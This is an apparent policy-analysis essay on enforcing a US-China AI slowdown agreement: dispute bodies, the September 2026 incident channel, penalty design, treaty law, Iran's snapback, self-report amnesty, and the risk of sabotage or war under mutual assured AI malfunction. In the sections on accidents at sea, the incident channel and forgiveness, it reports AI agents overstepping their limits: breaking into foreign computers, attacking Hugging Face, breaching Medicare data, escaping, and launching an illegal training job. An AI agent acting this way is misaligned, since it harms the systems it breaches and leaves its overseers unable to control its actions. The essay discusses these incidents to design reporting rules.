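Scher and colleagues would let more states join the Council, but adding members would not help while the vetoes remained. Barring the accused from voting would help, but in a council of two it would leave the accuser as the only judge. The two governments would probably not let other states outvote them on a matter this important.

A better solution might be for the technical body to send its report to both governments automatically, unless both voted to stop it. The Council would decide only how to respond. A veto could then block a penalty but not hide a count of 10,000 undeclared chips. If American and Chinese inspectors disagreed about what they had seen, the report could include both accounts.

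### Outside tribunals

A tribunal keeps a state from judging its own case, but the United States and China have both rejected rulings they disliked. The United States withdrew from the case Nicaragua had brought against it at the International Court of Justice in 1985, before the court ruled on American actions in Nicaragua. China refused to take part when the Philippines challenged its South China Sea claims before an arbitration tribunal in 2013. The tribunal ruled largely for the Philippines almost three and a half years later, and China declared the decision void.

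A great power can also disable a tribunal from within. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. The United States could not block rulings, so it blocked the appointment of new appeal judges. Since December 2019 there have been too few judges to hear appeals.

Tribunals can rule quickly. Arbitrators at the Olympic Games aim to settle disputes within 24 hours, because a ruling after the race would come too late. A small panel appointed in advance could decide narrow questions about an AI treaty about as quickly, such as exactly when a new data centre becomes reportable. Governments might accept such rulings because each could benefit from the next one. They are much less likely to let the panel decide whether a rival is secretly building superintelligence.

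### Accidents at sea

Some incidents need no judge if the parties have agreed in advance how to handle them. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often shadowed each other at close range, and their aircraft flew low over each other's decks. Several ships collided. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required captains to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles. The navies had to warn of dangerous exercises and exchange information about collisions through their attachés in each other's capitals. Officers from both navies met every year to review what had gone wrong.

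Nobody had to prove what a captain had intended. The negotiators did not agree on a minimum distance between ships, so the officers had to judge each case by ordinary seamanship. They did this mostly in private, and the meetings continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War.

A similar agreement could cover AI agents that break into foreign computers. The lab responsible would have to stop the agents, preserve their records and warn the other country within a fixed time, whatever the agents had been trying to do. Engineers from both sides could review the incidents once a year.

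But such an agreement only works well for behaviour that both sides want to avoid. In 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Black Sea waters where the Soviet Union said they had none. Rules about safe distances could not settle that dispute. Similarly, rules about runaway agents would not settle a dispute over an illegal training run.

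A warning also needs somebody to receive it, and technology cannot ensure that. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and for hours Chinese officials did not answer the American ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023 and its defence secretary asked to speak to his counterpart, China refused, saying the United States had not created the proper atmosphere. A common explanation is that China thinks crisis lines encourage more American patrols near China by making them safer. Chinese officials may also be unwilling to speak before their leaders have decided what to say.

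### The incident channel of September 2026

Xi and Trump agreed to two AI measures during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. According to the text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".

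Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text, which is almost the same but calls the technology AI throughout. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording. The next exchange was due "in" November in the Chinese text, rather than "by" November as in the American one. Xinhua adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

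According to the fact sheet, the leaders also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text does not mention this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is mostly about Trump's taste in names, but under a binding agreement, a government that wanted to avoid reporting an escaped agent could argue that the agent was not superintelligent.

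Neither text defines an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The attack on Hugging Face might have met that standard, but the Medicare breach probably would not have.

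In a November 10 speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the United States and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that nobody should have illusions about their differences. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

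Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave November 27 as the confirmed date for the next round of the dialogue. As of early December, there was no public sign that the channel was working or had carried an alert.

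Trade officials run the US-China AI dialogue. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, set it up under the two countries' trade talks and have already held a first session, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The channel therefore has senior people who speak to each other regularly, which the military line often lacked. But this arrangement ties the channel to the trade dispute. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in November over the new American chip rules, and the trade truce runs out in January. If the trade talks broke down, the two governments could lose their AI channel just as they became more suspicious of each other.

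The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. For now, then, private talks are the only one of the four arrangements that looks at all likely.

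### What notice could do for a slowdown

Early notice can make an accident look less like an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government thinks an intrusion by foreign AI agents is equally likely to be an accident or an attack. If the other side would report 60% of accidents within a day but only 10% of attacks, a report within a day raises the government's estimate that the intrusion was an accident from 50% to about 86%. The victim also learns whom to call, which might have kept OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach from sitting unread in a public inbox.

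But with the same numbers, a day of silence lowers the chance that the suspected breach was an accident to about 31%. Silence looks worse once a channel exists, even though the other government may not know about the incident yet. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until nine days after they broke in, so Washington could not have warned anyone before then. Governments that want credit for prompt notice will first have to make their labs look for such incidents and report them.

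The channel as announced would do little to verify a slowdown. It covers incidents, so neither government would have to report a lab's training run, even if it were the largest in history. Neither text obliges a government to answer questions or show evidence, and a government that had ordered an attack could report it as an accident. Trump also said after the September summit that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

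*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The two governments could start by exchanging test messages. Operators in Washington and Moscow have done this on their hotline every hour for decades, so each side knows that somebody is there to answer. Washington and Beijing could later use their channel for notices of large training runs, and then for questions that each side must answer within a few days.

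## Penalties that deter without ending the agreement

A government that plans to cheat will be deterred only if it expects a response that outweighs its gains, and having to answer questions will not do that. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in his 1960 RAND study *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection does not deter anyone who expects to come out ahead anyway. He raised the same problem in the title of his January 1961 article in *Foreign Affairs*, "After Detection—What?"

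### Restoring the balance or punishing the cheat

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that Iklé was pessimistic about most responses to violations. He thought people would forget a violation too quickly for world opinion to be an effective penalty. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious violator more than an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them for the sake of other policies. He thought sanctions needed to be backed by military measures. These could be "restorative", returning the injured country to where it would have been without the agreement, or go further and leave the violator worse off.

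A response that only cancels a violator's gain is a weak deterrent. If inspectors catch 60% of violations, the violator gains 40% of the time and otherwise loses nothing. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". With AI, the response may not even restore the balance, because a lab that starts its own large training run after discovering a rival's is still months behind.

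Punishment deters better but also hurts the country that imposes it. Iklé wrote that governments must be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice", paying more for defence and risking a faster arms race. If a government joined a slowdown because it thought fast AI development was dangerous, its rival may doubt that it would carry out a threat to speed up.

### Are most breaches deliberate?

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), thought this approach exaggerated the need for punishment. They argued that governments seldom break treaties wilfully. Breaches more often occur because the wording is unclear, the government lacks the means to do what it promised, or the promised changes take time. They cite a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations that found only 40 interesting cases in which an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply.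 Sanctions are costly and hard to organise, so they would rely on clearer rules, practical help and discussion.

Their point about the means to comply applies well to AI. An air pollution treaty binds governments but has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, and a government can pass the right laws and still fall short. Likewise, a government could sincerely promise a slowdown and then find that its regulator had too few engineers to audit the labs.

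Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may only mean that governments choose easy treaties. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less without making more mistakes because it has switched to simpler music. They call a treaty's difficulty its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. SALT II, the American-Soviet missile agreement of 1979, was shallow by this measure because it allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%.

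In one model, two countries each charge a 100% tariff. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts make cheating more tempting and so need longer retaliation, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper cuts require longer retaliation regardless.

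The great powers agreed to unusually deep naval limits in Washington in 1922, and compliance was unusually poor. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. American officials knew of or suspected some of the Japanese violations but did little about them. Ambiguous wording explains some disputes over Japan's island bases, but not the oversized ships.

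A serious AI slowdown would be deep, because both governments expect wealth and power from faster progress, so Downs and colleagues are probably right that it would need real penalties. A duty to give notice of large training runs would be much shallower, and the methods of Chayes and Chayes might be enough. The AI incidents of 2026 also fit their account better than a theory of calculated cheating, so a treaty that punished every breach as deliberate would often punish unintended ones.

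### Penalties when alarms can be false

Economists studied a similar problem in secret cartels, where firms agree to sell less to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel in which each firm sees the market price but not how much its rivals sell. A low price may mean that somebody cheated or only that customers bought less. Whenever the price falls below an agreed level, the firms start a price war of fixed length, then return to cooperation.

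The threat of a price war stops the firms from cheating, so every price war that does happen punishes them for weak demand. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. To deter cheating, an AI agreement that relied on uncertain alarms would likewise sometimes have to penalise a country that had probably done nothing wrong.

How often this happens and how much damage it does depend on the length of the penalty. Suppose monitoring produces a false alarm in 2% of months. If the first alarm ends the agreement, the agreement lasts an average of 50 months (1 ÷ 0.02), even if nobody cheats. If each alarm instead brings a three-month penalty, after which cooperation resumes, there are on average 50 months of cooperation for every 3 of penalty, so penalties take up about 6% of the time (3 ÷ 53).

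Suppose that a month of cheating raises the chance of an alarm from 2% to 60%. Let c be a cheating country's loss from one month of penalty, compared with an average month under the agreement. Cheating for a month adds (0.60 − 0.02) × 3c = 1.74c to its expected penalties, so the three-month penalty deters cheating only if the country gains less than about 1.7c from that month. A twelve-month penalty would deter gains of up to about 7c, but compliant countries would spend 19% of their time under penalties.

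Requiring better evidence deters cheating with less time under penalty than lengthening penalties does. The standard described earlier, three independent positive tests, caught 73% of cheats and wrongly penalised a site about once in 33 years. A three-month penalty would then deter cheating for gains of up to 2.2c and be in force less than 1% of the time.

These calculations assume that both governments know the alarm rates, care as much about next year as about this month, and return to cooperation when the penalty ends. They also assume that the gain from cheating in one month doesn't carry over to the next. That is reasonable for a cartel, whose members sell their extra output once, but doubtful for AI, because a lab that learns something from an illegal run can use it in every later run.

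### When no penalty is large enough

Permanent retaliation is a larger threat than any fixed penalty, but it is still limited. With the same numbers, a compliant country can expect the agreement to last another 50 months before a false alarm ends it. A month of cheating therefore carries an expected loss of 0.58 × 50 = 29 months of the agreement's benefits.

Suppose the month of cheating also has a 10% chance of producing a decisive advantage, which the government values at 500 months of those benefits. The expected gain is 50 months of benefits, so even permanent retaliation would not deter the government. If the chance were 1%, the expected gain would be 5 months, and the threat of suspending all the benefits for a year would be more than enough to deter it.

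A country that already had a decisive advantage could ignore penalties, so they can deter only while inspectors are likely to find a project before it succeeds. If a government believes one secret training run could give it that advantage, deterring it requires earlier detection or a lower cap, and sanctions cannot replace these measures.

### Forgiveness

Tit-for-tat is a simple way to make penalties fit the offence. A government using it begins by cooperating, then copies whatever the other side did last. It works badly when governments make mistakes. If one side wrongly retaliates, the other retaliates in response, and the two can keep alternating until another mistake breaks the pattern. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that any level of error, however low, makes the results drastically worse. Sometimes cooperating regardless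 of what the other side did last can repair this without letting that side exploit the generosity.

In a standard example, two players get 3 points each if both comply, while a player who cheats a compliant partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing. Cheating once gains a player 2 points but loses 3 in the next round if the partner retaliates, so the partner can forgive up to one time in three without making cheating worthwhile. Governments would be unlikely to decide at random whether to retaliate, but they could get a similar effect by responding with something smaller than the suspected breach. If each side answered with two-thirds of what it thought it had suffered, a dispute that began by mistake would shrink to less than a tenth of its original size after six responses.

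A country that breaks the rules by accident can also help by accepting the response without retaliating, which Wu and Axelrod (1995) call contrition in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They found that generosity was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors, and that contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly when the other players had adapted. But the errors they studied are mistakes in carrying out a choice, which the player who made them can recognise. Contrition would therefore suit a lab whose agents had launched an illegal training job, but it would not help a country falsely accused over a cryptocurrency mine. That country has done nothing wrong, so it needs its accuser to be generous.

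### Responses short of withdrawal

The table lists the main responses roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | Effect on a cheat | How easily governments can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand for an explanation** | Commits it to a story that inspectors can check | Nothing to undo |
| **Extra monitoring** | Makes the next breach easier to catch | Easily, though inspectors remember what they saw |
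| **Pause at the suspected site** | Stops the suspected run during the inquiry | Within hours, but the lost time is gone |
| **Matching relaxation by the other party** | Removes some or all of its relative gain | Hardly at all once new models exist |
| **Loss of chips or cloud access** | Slows its growth, or stops rented work at once | Quickly for cloud access, slowly if it has changed suppliers |
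| **Economic sanctions** | Hurts its wider economy | Slowly, because lifting them is politically difficult |
| **Suspension or withdrawal** | Ends the agreement's benefits | Suspension can end on a fixed date; withdrawal needs a new agreement |

Ignoring a small breach may encourage a larger one. Before building the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union had put other radars as far as 400 kilometres from its border, arguably too far inland for the treaty, and the United States did not react. Chayes and Chayes report that some people thought this encouraged the Soviets to build Krasnoyarsk about 700 kilometres inland. Nobody can prove the connection, but asking about the earlier radars would have had little downside.

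A pause is the most useful response while the facts are in doubt, because it stops a suspected advantage from growing and gives inspectors time to work. It is also fairly cheap, since idling 10,000 chips for 30 days costs about $14 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The accuser could deposit that sum and forfeit it if the site proved compliant, which would discourage frivolous complaints. Many sites also serve customers such as hospitals, so it would be better to stop only large training jobs, for example by restricting the connections between chips. Inspectors would still have to watch for the job restarting elsewhere.

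Matching relaxation lets the injured country exceed its limit by as much as the violator exceeded its own. The threat is credible because the injured country may want to go faster anyway. But it is the least suitable response to an uncertain alarm. Both countries would then develop AI faster, perhaps because of a mistake, and they could not unlearn what they had learned, whatever investigators later found. Matching relaxation should therefore come later in the sequence of penalties than a loss of cloud access, even though it seems milder, and the extra allowance should have a fixed size and an end date.

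In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues list export controls, sanctions and visa bans, as well as disrupting a dangerous project if needed. They expect the coalition to be able to pressure reluctant countries into complying, which might well work against a small country. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in 1994, said sanctions were instrumental in getting its leaders to accept Washington's terms. But the United States and China would lead the coalition, so if either were the suspect, the coalition would have to pressure one of its own two leaders.

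Other countries might not join in the penalties either. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's nuclear breach, and that East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's. Brazil may not feel threatened by a breach that helps China or the United States overtake the other.

### What the law allows

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out when one party's breach lets the others stop complying with a treaty. The breach must be "material", which means an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the injured state may then suspend or end all or part of the agreement. China has joined the convention, and the United States accepts much of it as customary law without having joined.

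When one party breaches a treaty among three or more states, the others can suspend or terminate it if they all agree. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any innocent party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. That last rule suits arms control, since a country cannot stay within its limit towards some states while exceeding it towards another.

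The Vienna Convention's default rules on treaty breaches fit an AI slowdown badly in two ways. Under Article 60, violating an essential provision is a material breach however small the violation, so a lawyer could call a run 1% over the cap a material breach. The convention also requires three months' notice before a state ends or suspends a treaty, except in cases of special urgency, and waiting that long could use up half of a six-month lead. But parties can write their own rules for breaches, and an AI agreement should define both a minimum size of breach for suspension and a shorter notice period.

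An injured state can also take countermeasures, acts that would normally break its obligations but are lawful as a response to another state's breach. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and must aim to bring the violator back into compliance rather than punish it. They should be reversible as far as possible and cannot involve force. The injured state must first ask the violator to comply. It must also give notice and offer to negotiate, unless it needs to act urgently to protect its rights.

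A dispute over the Danube shows how a state can exceed these limits. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on a joint dam project with Czechoslovakia, which responded in 1992 by diverting most of the river's water into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was not a proportionate countermeasure. The court also held that Hungary had failed to terminate the treaty, so the treaty was still in force.

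If a state takes countermeasures over a breach that turns out not to have happened, it commits a breach itself, even if the mistake was sincere. Governments therefore have a legal reason to prefer steps that are lawful whether or not a breach occurred. Refusing to sell chips, for example, is usually lawful unless a trade agreement or other treaty requires the sale.

Proportionality also conflicts with deterrence. Downs and colleagues point out that a penalty has to outweigh what the cheating state gained, whether or not it matches the harm to the other side. When inspectors miss some violations, a penalty equal to a single month's gain is too small. An agreement should therefore specify its penalties in advance, because states can consent to larger penalties than general international law would let one state impose on another.

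### Iran and the automatic penalty

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to include a penalty, known as "snapback", that no great power could veto. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. If a party to the deal complained of significant non-performance, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so bring the sanctions back, which meant Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran.

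The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the nuclear limits in 2019 and said it was responding to the American withdrawal. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in 2020, nearly all the Council's other members replied that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal.

On August 28, 2025, Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback themselves. They offered to delay it for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The governments did not reach a deal. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes on September 19, and a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deadline failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned at the end of September.

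Snapback worked as a legal device. Iran's supporters could not block it, and the procedure took 30 days as planned. But Russia and China declared the result invalid, and the Council cannot make a permanent member enforce sanctions it rejects. Iran did not return to compliance, and in November it ended a September arrangement to resume inspections. The Israeli and American strikes that June had also affected its decisions, so snapback alone cannot explain what Iran did.

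The penalty's design helps explain why it came six years after Iran first exceeded the limits. It restored all the UN sanctions at once, and the European governments could use it only once, so they saved it as a last resort. Their right to use it was due to expire in October 2025, so they had to decide by then, whether or not the timing was good. American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage that snapback threatened, which left Iran with less to lose.

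An automatic penalty for an AI breach should therefore be small, repeatable and limited in time, and it should depend on as few governments as possible. Closing part of a data centre for 30 days would require only inspectors who already had access to it, whereas a worldwide ban on chip sales would require dozens of customs services to cooperate. The host government could still block the closure by expelling the inspectors, but that would be an unambiguous breach.

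### What each side can withhold

The United States and China can each hurt the other by cutting off supplies. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and the United States and its allies control much of the equipment for making them. China refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets for cars, weapons and electronics. Chinese export limits disrupted car production abroad in 2025, and late that year the two governments suspended some of their restrictions on each other.

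Losing chip supplies would hurt Chinese AI development directly, but not quickly, because China would keep the chips it had. The United States also already restricts sales of the best chips, so it cannot threaten to cut those off. It could create a stronger penalty by allowing some sales under the agreement and stopping them after a breach. The drawbacks are that China would gain computing power from the start and might stockpile chips while it complied.

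China's restrictions would hurt American manufacturers before they hurt American labs. They might still persuade a president, but a shortage of magnets would not stop a training run. If the treaty relied on supply restrictions, Beijing would probably complain that the penalties China faced fell on AI while those America faced did not. Washington could reply that the Chinese restrictions hurt more voters.

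Shutting down the same share of each country's declared computing power would be fairer. As a hypothetical example, if the United States had 5 million H100-equivalents and China had 1 million, a 5% penalty would idle 250,000 in the United States or 50,000 in China. Inspectors could seal the chips for a set period and confirm they stayed off. The penalty would not depend on who made the chips or who mined the metals. It would fall more lightly on a country that also had hidden chips, which is another reason to count them well before any dispute.

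### Amnesty for prompt reporting

Suppose a lab discovers that it has exceeded the cap by mistake, and inspectors have a 60% chance of finding out. If the penalty is the same whether or not the government reports the breach, the government is better off staying silent. It is better off reporting only if doing so cuts the penalty by more than 40%.

American aviation has such a rule. Since the 1970s, pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA have been able to avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and a pilot cannot use it if the regulator has found another violation in the previous five years. The system has collected many reports of dangerous mistakes that officials would otherwise have missed.

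A full amnesty would be too generous for AI, because a government could break the cap deliberately and confess when it expected inspectors to arrive. A government that reports its own breach should avoid the penalty but give up what it gained. Deleting the model would not be enough, because nobody could be sure every copy was gone, and the lab would still know what it had learned. A better rule would subtract the excess computing from the lab's next permitted run, perhaps twice over. The government should also have to report the breach within a few days of discovering it and before the other side asks about it.

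It is better to start the amnesty deadline when the lab discovers a breach than when its government does, provided that domestic law makes labs report to their own government within a day or two. If the deadline runs from the government's discovery, officials may prefer not to ask. But without a domestic reporting rule, a government could lose its amnesty because a company stayed silent. In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it emailed the Australian government.

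## When suspicion could lead to sabotage or war

Penalties take time to work, and a government that thinks a rival is close to a decisive advantage may not wait for them. It might try to stop the suspected project by sabotaging or bombing it. An ambiguous breach could lead to an attack if the government believed four things:

1. The suspected breach could give the rival a decisive advantage.
2. Nobody can settle the suspicion before that happens.
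3. An attack would stop the project, or delay it long enough to matter.
4. The cost, including any retaliation, would be bearable.

An attack makes little sense if any one of these beliefs is missing, so an agreement does not have to disprove them all.

### Why a government might attack first

War destroys things that both sides value, so rivals can usually find a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 work on how settlements can fail even when each side knows everything about the other. Powell treats war as a commitment problem. A country whose power is about to grow can promise not to exploit it, but has no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger.

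Imagine two countries dividing something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20, so each expects 40 from fighting, and both would do better with an equal split. If one country's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year, the other could then expect only 8 from a war and might have to accept a deal worth little more, so it does better by fighting now, while it can still expect 40.

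If the chance were to rise only to 55%, the weaker country could still expect 36 next year, and a small concession today would make up for the loss. An agreement that slows AI progress should keep shifts in power this small. A secret breach could make the shift large again, and the rival might have to guess whether a breach had occurred.

A simple rule shows how confident a government would need to be. An attack looks worthwhile when

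P × S × L > C

In this model, a state expects to gain from attacking if P × S × L is greater than C, where P is the probability of a breach, S is the chance that the attack succeeds, L is the feared loss and C is the cost of attacking. If S is 50%, C is 10 and L is 100, the threshold for attacking is 20% confidence that a breach has occurred. If L rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 2%, and almost any unexplained building could arouse that much suspicion.

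The harm a government expects from attacking matters just as much. If the attack might start a nuclear war and the government rates that expected harm at 200, it needs 40% confidence to justify attacking over a feared loss of 1,000, and a feared loss of 100 cannot justify an attack at all. A covert cyberattack might have only a 20% chance of success, but if its expected harm is 1, the government needs just 5% confidence to justify it over a feared loss of 100. Governments are therefore much more likely to try covert sabotage than missiles, and the greater danger may come when the victim finds out.

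### Whether a breach could be decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang argue that countries fear an enormous loss if a rival gains sole control of superintelligence. They argue that the rival could speed up all its military research at once. It might learn to locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that worked, and so escape nuclear retaliation.

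The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). An attack on a nuclear arsenal has to work the first time, without a realistic test beforehand. The defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If missile defences became too good, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities. A country that can still destroy a few of the attacker's cities is dangerous to invade, however good the attacker's drones are.

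Fearon's argument is convincing about conquest, but a government could still want to prevent a smaller loss, such as permanent economic dependence. Governments also act on what they believe, even when it is wrong. A president who says that whoever wins AI wins is going against the advice of Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, that the leading country should not oversell AI's military potential when its rival is insecure.

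In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields long before others. Discoveries would also need testing, and new weapons would need factories. If he is right, no single breach would do much to decide the competition. He also says that most reports of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual competition in which adopting AI widely matters as much as having the best model. But he accepts that a single profound threshold could change this, and recursive self-improvement is the obvious candidate.

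### Whether waiting is safe

A government can also wait for inspectors to confirm a breach before attacking. This avoids the cost of attacking an innocent country but risks acting too late. Suppose the government sees a 30% chance of a breach and fears a loss of 100, with the same odds and cost of attack as before. Attacking now is worth 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5. Waiting is better if the chance that an attack after confirmation would still be in time is above about 42%. With a feared loss of 1,000, that chance has to be above 95%.

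Fast inspections therefore help a great deal when the feared loss is moderate, but when it is extreme, even a small risk of being too late can favour an attack. This is another reason for a low cap.

Estimates differ on how much time there would be. David Abecassis, a co-author of MIRI's draft treaty, has argued that fully automated AI research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections give months to years. A week-long procedure would be quick enough for the paper's timetable but too slow for Abecassis's.

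### Whether an attack would work

Big data centres are easy targets. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that no current defence protects a building above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long, and spies or hackers could still get in. An attacker could also corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, adds that China might stop the United States from trusting an American model with military work merely by claiming to have planted malicious code in it.

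But an attack has to do lasting damage. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a lab can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. That is a good argument against trying to destroy a whole industry, though a government might need to stop only one training run.

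An arms control agreement makes declared data centres easier to hit. But the project most likely to cause alarm is one at an undeclared site, and a government unsure what a building contains cannot be sure that bombing it would stop the project.

Retaliation is the main reason to doubt that a state could bear the consequences of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might accept some risk of American domination rather than risk a nuclear response.

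Delaney roughly estimates that, in a race the United States is leading, there is a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If China expected this, he gives a 60% chance that it would set back American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25% chance of a slowdown forced by sabotage. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China causes such a setback and the United States does not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest that a forced slowdown would carry a serious risk of war.

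### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of attack can keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state does not try to gain a monopoly on superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable the project. They say the leading AI powers are already in this position.

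Governments' responses would escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities. To prevent misunderstandings, each side would tell the other in advance which actions would provoke which responses. Governments would build data centres far from cities and avoid hardening them against attack, because fortifying one might suggest that its owner was planning a bid for dominance. Inspections would help governments identify sites that only serve customers and spare them from attack.

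The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in several ways. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but Wildeford and Delaney ask which AI development should provoke sabotage. A country could advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A rival might also miss these steps. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the theory assumes.

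Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threshold does exist, which is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human help. They add that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on the power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them. But someone attacking a power grid knows they are doing it, while a lab that gradually automates its research may honestly think it is still below the threshold.

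In an early commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) questioned whether sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope for the best. This objection is weaker under a slowdown, because a country that complies keeps its lawful labs and customers, which it could lose to sabotage.

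Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Each superpower knew it could retaliate after being hit, so it did not have to strike early, whereas MAIM relies on striking early. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's labs almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information could lead to an early or mistaken attack, but blame the AI race rather than their proposal. They say MAIM would give rivals a reason to accept inspections, since a government that can show what its data centres are doing is less likely to have them attacked.

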